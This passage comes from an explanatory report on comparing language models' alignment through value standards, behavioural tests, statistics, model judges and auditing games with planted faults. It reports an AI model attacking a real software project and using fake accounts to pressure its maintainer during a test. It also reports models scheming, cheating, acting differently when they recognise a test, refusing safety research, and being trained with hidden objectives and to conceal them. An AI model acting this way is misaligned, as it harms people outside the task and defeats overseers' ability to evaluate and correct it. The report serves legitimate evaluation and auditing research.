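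The argument therefore depends on the disagreement over standards, not on Arrow's theorem. The best replies are attempts to limit that disagreement or to find a fair way of dealing with it.

### Replies to the argument

People who disagree about the best model may still agree about which ones are unacceptable. Gabriel suggests human rights as a shared minimum, because people from different traditions support them for different reasons. The third party would then not have to settle every moral question before rejecting a model that helps users plan violence.

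The reply is convincing for extreme cases but is less useful for comparing two models that both seem decent. Gabriel notes that rights against being harmed have wide support but give little guidance on many ordinary choices, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. One review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines found growing agreement on principles such as transparency and fairness, but substantial disagreement about what they meant. The result can also depend on where the minimum is set. In the invented scores, requiring at least 0.75 for avoiding harm would exclude Model A, and requiring at least 0.65 for respect for user choice would exclude Model B.

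A second reply is to accept the disagreement and look for a fair way to choose the standard. People could vote on it, or ask what they would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or place in society, a thought experiment that Rawls called the veil of ignorance. Gabriel (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, argues that alignment should aim for the principles that fair processes produce. For example, a community could vote on the weights for the three criteria before anyone sees the models' scores, so that nobody can choose weights to favour a particular model.

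This reply seems the most useful for the third party, because people can accept a fair decision that goes against them without agreeing with it. But current methods may fall well short of a fair process. MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) summarises an argument by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov that crowdsourcing, RLHF and training on written principles do not make a model's morally controversial answers politically legitimate or give people enough reason to believe them. A small team that surveys only its own members has an even weaker claim to speak for anyone else.

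Another possibility is that some values are correct. People disagree about many questions that have right answers, and a model that defended slavery would be worse than one that condemned it, even if every local voter approved of slavery. Gabriel accepts that whole societies have made grave moral mistakes and warns against tying AI too closely to present opinion. This supports the view that aligning a model with a community's values is different from aligning it with what is morally right. The third party would still have to decide which disputed values are correct and how to justify its choice to people who disagree.

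### Models that represent several views

A builder might try to avoid the choice by making a model that represents many values. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways of doing this. Suppose 60 per cent of a population supports lowering the voting age and 40 per cent opposes it:

- An "Overton pluralistic" model sets out all the reasonable positions in its answer.
- A "steerable" model argues for whichever acceptable position the user requests.
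- A "distributionally pluralistic" model gives a single answer, supporting the change in 60 per cent of conversations and opposing it in 40 per cent.

One model may be unable to do all three, so a third party that values pluralism still has to choose which kind to reward.

Ordinary tuning may reduce the third kind. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to survey questions with those of people in the United States, using a measure on which zero is a perfect match. The distance was 0.37 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model and 0.53 for the tuned version. They found a similar change in most of the models they tested. Whether this is a fault depends on the model's purpose, since a bank, for example, would not want its chatbot's advice to vary at random in proportion to public opinion.

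Pluralism also needs limits. Presenting every view equally can make a fringe claim look respectable, and reproducing opinions in proportion to how common they are can reproduce prejudice. Someone must decide which answers are reasonable and which positions a user may request, and people with different values will decide differently.

### Testing a model against its builder's own target

A builder who chooses the corpus, the preference data and the test will tend to find that the model is aligned, even without meaning to deceive anyone. If the second team's code omits privacy, the team will probably write no essays or test questions about it. The model could then score perfectly on the team's test and still reveal users' secrets.

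Using the same material for training and testing adds to the problem. Achintalwar and colleagues describe a system for IBM's conduct guidelines in which one component produces data for both. They also have people write new prompts and compare the tuned model's replies with an untuned model's, which can reveal where tuning made the replies worse. This is a worthwhile safeguard, but the comparison still concerns the company's own rules.

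Repeated testing can inflate the result too. Suppose a team trains ten equally good versions of a model, and chance shifts each test score with a standard deviation of two points. The highest score will be about three points too high on average. If the team releases that version and reports that score, the score will overstate the model's alignment. Testing the chosen version on a fresh set of questions would remove this error, but not the gap in the code.

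*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* warns of "alignment-washing", in which an alignment process gives a false impression of ethical compliance. A builder's own test can still show that a model follows the published code, which some customers want to know. Any failures the builder reports are also credible evidence, because reporting them is against its interest.

An outside target, written by people who trained neither model, applies the same standard to both and may cover subjects their builders overlooked. It also imposes its writers' values. Achintalwar and colleagues mention a Chinese law that requires AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values", which many builders elsewhere would reject as a measure of alignment. Even a well-meant general standard can be a poor measure of a specialised model. A medical assistant might lose marks under a rule against profanity for naming parts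 of the body, and a model trained to care about animals would get no credit for it under a standard that leaves them out.

*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2026) compares a model with others from different companies, which avoids having to choose a correct answer. One of its methods measures how much, on average, the model's replies differ in meaning from the other models' replies to the same questions. A large difference can reveal censorship or a company's undisclosed policy. But a model that told the truth where all the others repeated a falsehood would also differ from them, so the method can detect an unusual model without showing whether it is better or worse.

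The third party could use such a comparison to find the subjects on which Models A and B differ most. It could then judge both models by the first team's stated aims, the second team's code and an outside standard, and publish all three results. If the same model did better on every criterion in all three, the choice of standard would not change which model ranked higher. If each model did better by its own team's standard, the third party could leave users to decide which standard they share.

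## Behavioural tests that compare two models

Once the third party has chosen its standards, it has to find out how Models A and B behave. The kind of test, the instructions given to the model, the number of trials and who grades the replies can each change which model scores higher.

### Four kinds of test

Suppose the third party wants to know how willingly each model accepts correction. It could test this in four ways:

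| Kind of test | What the model receives | What the tester records |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | A story about an AI whose developers want to change it, with two possible actions | Which action the model picks |
| Values questionnaire | The statement "Developers should be free to change an AI's goals" and a scale of agreement | How far the model agrees |
| Open conversation | A user who argues over many turns that the assistant should resist its developers | A score for the replies, usually from another model |
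| Agentic scenario | A simulated office with email, files and a notice that a new model will take over tomorrow | What the model does with its tools |

The first two take very little effort to run and score. The other two are closer to real use, but they take longer to build, and someone has to interpret what the model did.

A good result on one kind of test is weak evidence about the others. OpenAI's three midtrained models ranked differently on different tests. More worryingly, in July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation. The model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that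 attacking would harm real people. A questionnaire alone would have missed this behaviour. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

Models' answers to questionnaires also shift with the order and wording of the questions. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) put questions from a US census survey to 43 models. The models favoured certain positions and labels, such as the answer labelled A. When the researchers shuffled the answers to cancel this out, the responses moved towards random guessing. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that models answered a popular online political quiz differently when the researchers reworded the statements, changed the instruction that forced a choice, or let the models reply freely.

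Newer models may answer more consistently, but the third party can check this by asking each question in several wordings and orders. Suppose Model A agrees with a statement 70 per cent of the time and Model B 64 per cent, but a different wording changes the figures to 55 and 66 per cent. The third party then cannot use the questionnaire to rank the two models on that value, even by repeating it many times.

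### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the best-known attempt at such a comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house alignment tests on each other's public models in June and early July 2025. The tests covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of the safety filters that normally surround the models, so the results do not describe how ChatGPT or the Claude app behaves.

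*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. In the main test, a version of Claude Opus 4 that complies with any request played the users and their surroundings, starting from 250 short instructions. The scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. An ordinary Claude Opus 4 judged the conversations without seeing which model was being tested, except in the rare cases where a model named itself. On most measures, o3 did about as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests, including requests for advice on planning terrorist attacks.

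In a second test, Claude Sonnet 4 investigated each model 50 times and chose what to try. This time, o3 had no advantage over the two Claude models.

OpenAI (2025) published its half on the same day, and its tests produced several different leaders:

| Test | Run by | Best results |
|---|---|---|
| Following the system's instructions when a user's request conflicts with them | OpenAI | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, slightly ahead of o3 |
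| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training) | OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini |
| Stating facts about real people without web search | OpenAI | GPT-4o |
| Avoiding scheming, such as breaking a promise to a supervisor | OpenAI | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Refusing to help with misuse in simulated conversations | Anthropic | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 |

Some of these results depend on what the tester counts as good. In the test about real people, the Claude models made very few false statements by declining to answer far more often than o3. o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but also more false ones. A tester who thinks a false statement is much worse than a refusal would rank the Claude models higher, while one who mainly wants answers would rank o3 higher.

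The averages also hid a lot of variation. The scheming test had 13 scenarios, each run 100 times, and every model did especially well on some scenarios and especially badly on others. Replacing a few scenarios could therefore have changed the models' ranking.

Both companies warned against reading the results as precise comparisons, and there were biases in both directions. OpenAI had developed almost all its scheming scenarios by looking for failures in its own smaller reasoning models. Its conflicting requests came from people who had worked out how to mislead particular models. Anthropic had built its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults. Tests made this way tend to make the other company's model look better, because nobody has searched for its weak points.

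Anthropic's conversation tool favoured Claude, the model it was built for, because it passed commands to and from the model as plain text instead of using OpenAI's own format. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with their tools in about 6 per cent of transcripts. Anthropic also had to alter the blackmail scenarios before it could run them on o3 and o4-mini, so Bowman and colleagues did not compare those two models' rates with the others'. They think such scenarios are best used to prove that a model can misbehave, not to measure how misaligned it is.

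The third party could reduce the first bias by spending as long searching for failures in Model A as in Model B, then testing both models on every prompt it finds. If it used only the scenarios the second team developed while fixing Model B, Model A would probably look better than it is.

### Distance from a reference group

The distance that Arbabi and Kerschbaum measure between a model and a reference group requires no correct answers. A program converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and for each question they calculate:

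deviation of a model = average of (1 − similarity between its reply and each other model's reply)

The similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Averaging over all questions gives the model's overall deviation, and a significance test shows whether this exceeds the others' deviation by more than chance would explain.

They compared eight models and chat services on 100 questions about subjects that are politically sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1 on its Chinese developer's own service had a deviation of 0.056, compared with 0.023 for the rest, but the version that Amazon hosts did not stand out. Neither version stood out on 100 questions about sensitive subjects in American politics. Meta's chatbot stood out on 50 questions about Meta, but the openly released Llama 4 model behind it did not. A model's name is therefore not enough to identify the system tested.

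The distance measure can also flag a model because of its style. On the American questions, it flagged Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's chatbot. In their second method, Arbabi and Kerschbaum had a judge model score each reply for evasiveness, refusal and slanted framing, and it flagged neither. They recommend using the distance measure, which takes little compute, to find candidates and the judge to confirm them.

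The researchers trained a small Llama model on replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude in different proportions, and its deviation on the Chinese questions rose with DeepSeek's share. A builder could use the method to check whether training on conversations from another company's model has given a custom model the same restrictions.

However, the choice of reference group sets the baseline. Most of the models in the group were Western, and Arbabi and Kerschbaum accept that a group of Chinese models could give different results. If the third party compared Models A and B with gentle, deferential assistants, Model B's frankness would make it the outlier, but Model A could be the outlier if the assistants were blunt.

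A direct comparison needs no reference group. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, describe a test that the third party could use on any prompt:

1. Collect several replies from each model.
2. Measure how similar Model A's replies are to one another, and how similar they are to Model B's.
3. Calculate the gap between these two sets of similarities.
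4. Mix all the replies together, split them at random into two groups and calculate the gap again. Repeat this many times.

If only three of 999 random splits give a gap at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + 3) / (1 + 999), or 0.004, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Neither the test nor the distance measure can show which model gave better replies, but the test could pick out, for example, the 40 questions in a set of 500 whose replies people should read.

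### The same model under different instructions

The gap between the two versions of DeepSeek-R1 is an example of a more general problem. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) treats a deployed system's behaviour as depending on the model, the system around it (such as its instructions, memory and tools) and the context in which people use it. In the paper's example, one medical service passes each question straight to a model, while another uses the same model but makes it ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies first. The second service is safer, but testing the model alone could not reveal the difference.

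The surrounding system would matter little for ranking models if it improved or worsened every model by about the same amount. The researchers tested this with 180 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout each answered 15 medical, legal and technical questions under each of four system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation starts. Two trained coders, who did not know which instructions the model had received, scored each transcript from 0 to 2 on three qualities, including whether the reply helped the user check it, for example by stating its assumptions. The table gives the average scores for that quality on the 12 questions that left out important information.

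| System prompt | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Ask for missing information first | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Propose a plan and wait for approval | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Help the user verify the answer | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Llama did best as a plain chatbot, and Claude did best when the prompt asked for help with verification. A company that planned to use the verification prompt but chose its model from the plain chatbot scores would have picked Llama instead of Claude.

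Each average covers only 12 transcripts, so the differences between Llama's scores could be due to chance, but Claude's rise could not, since all 12 of its replies under the verification prompt received full marks. GPT-4o's lack of response to the verification prompt is puzzling, because the paper includes an illustrative conversation from outside the study in which GPT-4o, given the same kind of instruction, lists its confidence, its assumptions and ways to check the answer. The study had no real users and varied only the system prompt. It shows that a ranking can change with the instructions, but not how often this happens.

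Vishwarupe and colleagues also reviewed 16 widely used benchmarks. None scored whether a model helps users check its answers, and only one gave any credit for letting users control how the model works. Even if Model A beat Model B on all 16, the third party would know almost nothing about how they compare on either quality. To measure how instructions affect the models, the third party should test both under several system prompts that customers are likely to use and publish the results for each prompt separately.

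### How many tests are enough

Serious failures may be rare, which makes them hard to count. Suppose Model A completes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the probability of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The third party can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000, but it cannot rule out any lower rate. In general, the 95 per cent upper limit after n tests without a failure is about 3/n.

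A model that fails once in 1,000 uses would fail 1,000 times a day in a service that handles a million requests a day. If two models both pass the same 3,000 tests, their results are identical, even though one may fail a hundred times as often as the other in use.

To tell two failure rates apart, p₁ and p₂, the number of prompts needed for each model is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

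The value 1.96 gives the test at most a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when none exists, and 0.84 gives it an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of the stated size.

| True failure rates | Prompts needed per model |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 |

One model fails twice as often as the other in every row, but detecting the difference takes over ten times as many prompts each time the failure rates fall tenfold. With 23,500 prompts, the third party should expect about 24 failures from the better model and 47 from the worse one, and would still miss the difference one time in five.

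The prompts also have to be independent, but most large test sets contain many variations on a few ideas. A model that handles one version of a scenario well will probably handle the next one well. Suppose the third party writes 235 scenarios and has a language model produce 100 versions of each. If n is the total number of prompts, m is the number of versions of each scenario, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results within a scenario, the set gives as much information as n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent prompts. With a correlation of just 0.1, the 23,500 prompts give as much information as about 2,200 independent ones.

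Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty even about frequent failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. That is 21 per cent, but if the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between 11 and 35 per cent.

### Paired prompts and repeated training

Giving both models the same prompts usually makes a comparison more precise. Suppose the third party puts 1,000 prompts to each model. Both models fail on 60 of them, Model A alone fails on another 20, and Model B alone fails on another 40. Model A's failure rate is therefore 8 per cent and Model B's is 10 per cent. If the third party analysed these as two separate samples, the difference would not be statistically significant, since chance would produce one at least as large about 12 per cent of the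 time.

A paired analysis ignores the prompts on which the models had the same result, because those prompts contain no evidence about which is better. The remaining 60 prompts split 40 to 20:

z = (40 − 20) / √(40 + 20) = 2.58

A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 1 per cent of the time, so the same data now support a much firmer conclusion.

For rare failures, the benefit of shared prompts depends on how much the two models' failures overlap. If the worse model fails on every prompt where the better one fails, about 7,800 shared prompts are enough to tell a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 2 in 1,000. If the failures are unrelated, the number needed stays at about 23,500. Models A and B have the same base model and probably share some weaknesses, so the number they need should fall in between.

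These calculations compare two finished models, which is all a customer needs when choosing between them. A builder deciding whose method to copy needs to compare the methods themselves. If the first team repeated its training with a different random starting point, it would get a slightly different Model A. Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, and one method is really better by 4 points on average. The builder would need about ten training runs of each method to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference. Testing a single pair of models on a million prompts would not help, because it would only measure those two models more precisely.

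### Errors by model judges

Scoring 47,000 replies by hand is impractical, so a language model usually scores them. Its mistakes can change a ranking. In one of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that the Claude models did about as well as o3 after accounting for the automatic grader's errors.

A judge may also favour replies that resemble its own. Anthropic hid the models' names from its Claude judge but could not hide their style. Arbabi and Kerschbaum left their judge models out of the comparison for this reason, and used two judges from different companies. On scales with four or more points, agreement between the judges ranged from 0.37 to 0.85, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both judges still picked out the same two services, DeepSeek's and Meta's. Judges can therefore disagree about many individual replies and still agree on a large difference between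 models, but the third party could not count on such agreement if the difference were small.

False alarms are particularly damaging when failures are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90 per cent of real failures but also flags 1 per cent of acceptable replies. For true failure rates of 0.1 and 0.2 per cent, it would report:

- Model A: 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 99.9% = 1.09%
- Model B: 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.01 × 99.8% = 1.18%

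Model B fails twice as often as Model A, but the reported rates are nearly the same, and it would take about 220,000 prompts per model to tell them apart. If people recheck every reply the judge flags, 23,500 prompts per model are enough, and they would need to read about 530 replies.

Rechecking flagged replies will not reveal failures that the judge missed. If the judge catches 90 per cent of Model A's failures but only 45 per cent of Model B's, the two models will appear equally safe after rechecking even if Model B fails twice as often. This could happen if the second team trained Model B on conversations generated by the judge, making the judge more likely to pass Model B's bad replies. The third party should therefore have people read a random sample of the replies that the judge passed, although a sample of a few hundred will contain few rare failures, if any.

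### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that someone is testing it. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish test transcripts from records of real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rank them correctly about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that OpenAI models took fewer covert actions when their written reasoning treated the situation as a test than when it did not.

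The Mythos 5 incident shows how much test awareness complicates a comparison between models. UK AISI had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and had deliberately left internet access on. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting it. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), nobody was harmed. When the institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were in a test.

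XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why the newer models behaved better. Better training could explain the improvement, but so could the models' awareness that they were being tested. Either would produce the same fall in attack rates, so we can't use those rates to tell which explanation is right.

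Anthropic ran its own replays from a particular point in the original transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. The gap is far too large to be due to chance. But the other models were continuing a transcript that Mythos 5 had written, so the figures do not measure how often they would have reached that point by themselves.

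A model can misbehave even when it recognises a test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. In the original incident the targets were real people. The researchers therefore advise testers to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. Good behaviour in a test that the model has recognised is much less informative.

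If models can recognise tests, that could reverse their ranking, as an invented example shows. Suppose neither of two models ever fails a test it recognises. Model A recognises 80 per cent of tests and fails 5 per cent of the others, so its measured failure rate is 1 per cent. Model B recognises 20 per cent and fails 2 per cent of the others, so its measured rate is 1.6 per cent. Model A looks safer in the test, but it would fail two and a half times as often as Model B in real use if neither model treats real use as a test.

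The third party could compare only the transcripts in which neither model mentions a test, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Using more realistic prompts, especially ones taken from real conversations, is a better solution. A tester with access to the weights can also suppress the internal activity that accompanies this recognition. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misbehaviour increased in some cases.

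Refusals can leave a similar gap in the evidence, because they do not show what a model would have done if it had accepted the work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the Claude models frequently refused to take part in the research. UK AISI adds that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it was confident of success, which these tests might not catch.

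### What official procedures cover

The best-known official documents and testing programmes cover parts of this work, but none sets a procedure for ranking two models by alignment.

UK AISI comes closest to testing alignment directly. It looks for particular kinds of behaviour, such as sabotage, and publishes methods and findings for each one without combining them into an overall score. In July 2026, it reported finding cheating in all its tests of cyber capability.

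The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Organisations that follow it identify their risks, choose suitable measures and document the results, so two teams could both follow it and choose entirely different tests. In 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on performance, cost, security and the repetition of Chinese government narratives. The centre chose these criteria and compared the models on each one separately, with no general rule for deciding which model has better values.

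The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI covers evaluation in more detail. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models, so a small team's custom model would almost certainly fall outside it. Companies that sign it agree to assess four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider whether a model's tendencies, such as deception, could contribute to those risks.

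The code has one rule for comparing models. A company can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk if the model meets several conditions, including scoring no higher on relevant capability benchmarks. The rule helps companies avoid repeating work on weaker models. It would not help the third party much, because Models A and B started from the same base and probably have similar capabilities, but the teams set out to give them different values.

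## Audits of models with deliberately planted faults

A behavioural test measures something its author thought to test for. In an audit, people or AI agents search a model for unintended values or behaviour, including kinds that nobody named in advance. If the third party audits Model A and finds nothing, we can't tell from the audit alone whether Model A has no serious fault or the auditors missed one.

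Researchers test audits by planting a known fault in a model, hiding it from the auditors and counting how often the auditors find it. The count measures how well the audit works, not how well aligned any released model is. It helps a third party decide how far to trust an audit that finds no faults.

### The first auditing game

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed these exercises, which they call auditing games, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 the hidden objective of doing whatever reward models score highly, even where the scores are wrong. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the training method. The model was first trained on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate.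 Later training taught it to act on these biases and to conceal why.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. To succeed, a team had to name the single objective behind dozens of odd habits, so noticing the chocolate was not enough. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data. They tried unusual prompts, inspected the model's internal activity and searched the data, and all three succeeded. The fourth team could only converse with the model, and it failed.

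One team's failure is weak evidence that access made the difference, but later experiments with AI auditors also suggest that it did. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an agent that won the same game 13 per cent of the time. It tended to settle on an early idea and stop looking. Running many copies and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 per cent. Just four independent attempts, each with a 13 per cent chance, would produce at least one success about as often, so the copies probably shared many of the same mistakes. The most useful tools were those for examining the model's internal activity and for searching the training data by meaning. Anthropic had developed the agent on this game, which may have inflated its score.

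Auditors often have no training data to search, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool they can use without it. One copy of a model turns a piece of internal activity into a sentence, a second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from that sentence, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. An AI auditor using this tool without training data found the hidden objective 12 to 15 per cent of the time. Without the tool, it succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other tools for examining the model's internal activity. The sentences can be wrong, and some described phrases that did not occur in the text the model was reading. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and checks them by other methods.

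The game's results also depended on the particular model. Marks and colleagues had extracted information about the biases by making the model write the user's side of a conversation, which worked in 1.2 per cent of samples, and by making it describe "the assistant" from outside, which worked in 11.4 per cent. When Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the model on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with a slightly different recipe, both methods almost always failed. A method that succeeds against one planted fault can fail against a near copy of it, so a fair test of auditing needs many models.

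### AuditBench

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B and planted one of 14 hidden behaviours in each. The behaviours include flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic.

The researchers planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways. They trained some models on 40,000 synthetic documents that described evaluations in which the behaviour had appeared, and others on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They also trained every model not to admit the behaviour, using one of two versions of that training, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

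An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model. The agent could always set the model's instructions, send it messages and hold long conversations with it, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An investigation counted as a success if another model judged at least one guess correct. The researchers ran 16 investigations of each model with each tool, or 896 per tool.

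| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (plain conversation) | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Batches of replies whose opening words the tool supplies | 51.6% |
| Batches of messages the model writes in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Batches of raw text that the model continues | 58.0% |

The best tool drops the chat format and gives the model fragments of text to continue, as if it were still a base model. It raised success to 87 and 83 per cent on the two groups of document-trained models. Its overall success rate was 58.0 per cent, which implies only about 31 per cent on models trained on example conversations. In the harder of the two conversation-trained groups, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

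The form of the training probably explains this contrast. A model trained on thousands of reports about its own behaviour may write another when given the start of a document. If the model was trained on conversations instead, it has no description to reproduce, and the auditor has to find by chance a situation that triggers the behaviour.

How the agent used a tool mattered as much as which tool it used. In the successful version of text continuation, another model wrote 20 or 100 varied fragments at a time, ran them all and returned the results. When the agent had to write the fragments itself, the technique did no better than plain conversation, and in two-thirds of the runs the agent never tried it. The success rates describe only one investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was a small, fast model even in 2025. A more capable current model might do considerably better with the same tools.

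### Why Petri's summaries did not help

Petri expands short written instructions into long simulated conversations with a model and scores the results for worrying behaviour. Anthropic had used similar auditing agents in its assessments of Claude models and in its exchange of tests with OpenAI. In AuditBench, Petri ran its 106 standard scenarios on each model, and the investigator could read summaries of the 50 highest-scoring conversations.

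The summaries helped with some faults and hurt with others. With them, the investigator succeeded in 41 of 64 runs on the models that agree with users even when the users are wrong, compared with 17 in plain conversation. On the models that withhold information to protect animals, its successes fell from 60 of 64 to 37. Investigators that had read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those that hadn't. Half of the investigators with summaries used their questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which those without summaries hardly ever raised.

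Petri's standard scenarios mostly involve high-stakes sabotage, so a poor result on invented citations is weak evidence of how well it detects the faults it was meant to catch. A third party that used it on Models A and B would need to write scenarios about the subjects in the two teams' documents.

Petri's conversations are also easy to distinguish from real use, which matters because a model may behave differently in a test it recognises. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) developed a "realism win rate" to measure how realistic the conversations are. In audits for cheating on tasks, the rate was 4.6 per cent. Giving Petri real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised it to 32.8 per cent, with no significant change in how often the models cheated.

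### Comparing the inside of two related models

An auditor who has a model from before and after some training can compare the two directly. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave both models the same 10,000 passages of web text that had nothing to do with the training. At each of the first five tokens, they calculated:

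trace = average of (internal activity after training − internal activity before training)

The activity is a long list of numbers taken from the middle of the network. The researchers translated the trace into the words it most resembled. They also added a multiple of the trace to the model's activity while the model answered ordinary questions. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model trained on false facts about baking cakes responded with a baking manual.

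An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each of 33 models had been trained on. With the traces and five prompts, it identified the broad subject or purpose for 91 per cent of the models. An agent with 50 prompts but no traces did so for 39 per cent. For finer details, the rates were 30 per cent with the traces and 1 per cent without. One model had developed a strong preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers in which a reader would see no sign of cats. The agent identified the link to cats from the trace alone.

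These results depend on the training being narrow. If every training example concerns cakes, the model can reduce its errors by representing cakes all the time, and the method detects this constant bias. Mixing in ordinary web text removed most of it. With one part web text to ten parts cake documents, the traces were much weaker, and with equal parts, the agents' average grades were no higher than the grade for identifying only the topic. Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

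The method is therefore unlikely to extend to a model trained broadly on a large chosen corpus. Even the short final stage that Tice and colleagues used was half ordinary text, the proportion at which the traces became nearly useless in the mixing experiments. The chosen documents made up only 1 per cent of their longer midtraining stage. The mixing experiments used small models with about one to two billion parameters, so larger ones could behave differently. But a team that follows the usual advice to mix its documents with ordinary text would also hide them from this kind of audit. The calculation isn't possible for a model trained from scratch, such as talkie, because no earlier model has internal numbers that correspond to its own.

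Subtracting Model A's activity from Model B's would also mix the effects of every training stage, so the third party would again need the teams' intermediate models.

### Why internal tools disappointed in AuditBench

Tools for looking inside AuditBench's models gave mixed results, although the models are narrow enough that such tools should have done well. On the easier group of document-trained models, five of these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made almost no difference on the corresponding conversation-trained models, and on the two harder groups the investigator's success rate was 3 to 4 points lower with them than with plain conversation.

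Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent that received it. Recognising evidence for a known fault is much easier than guessing the fault from the evidence. For example, one tool breaks a model's internal activity into labelled features. For a model trained to cheat on impossible programming problems, these included the format of competitive programming questions. The agent saw them and asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never tested whether the model would fake a solution.

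Other tools produced too many false leads. One pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty, but the model then reported faults it did not have. Investigators with this tool succeeded only 22.3 per cent of the time, well below the rate for plain conversation with the model.

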